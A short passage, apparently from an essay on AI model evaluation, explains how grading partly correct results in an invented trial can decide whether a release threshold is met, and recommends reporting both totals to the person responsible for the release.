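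Evaluators still can't avoid every value judgement. Suppose three of the 15 successes with the model in the invented trial were only partly correct. A developer with a loss ratio of 10 could release the model if the graders counted those three as failures, leaving 12 successes, but not if they counted them as successes. The evaluators should report both totals and let whoever is responsible for the release decide which to use.
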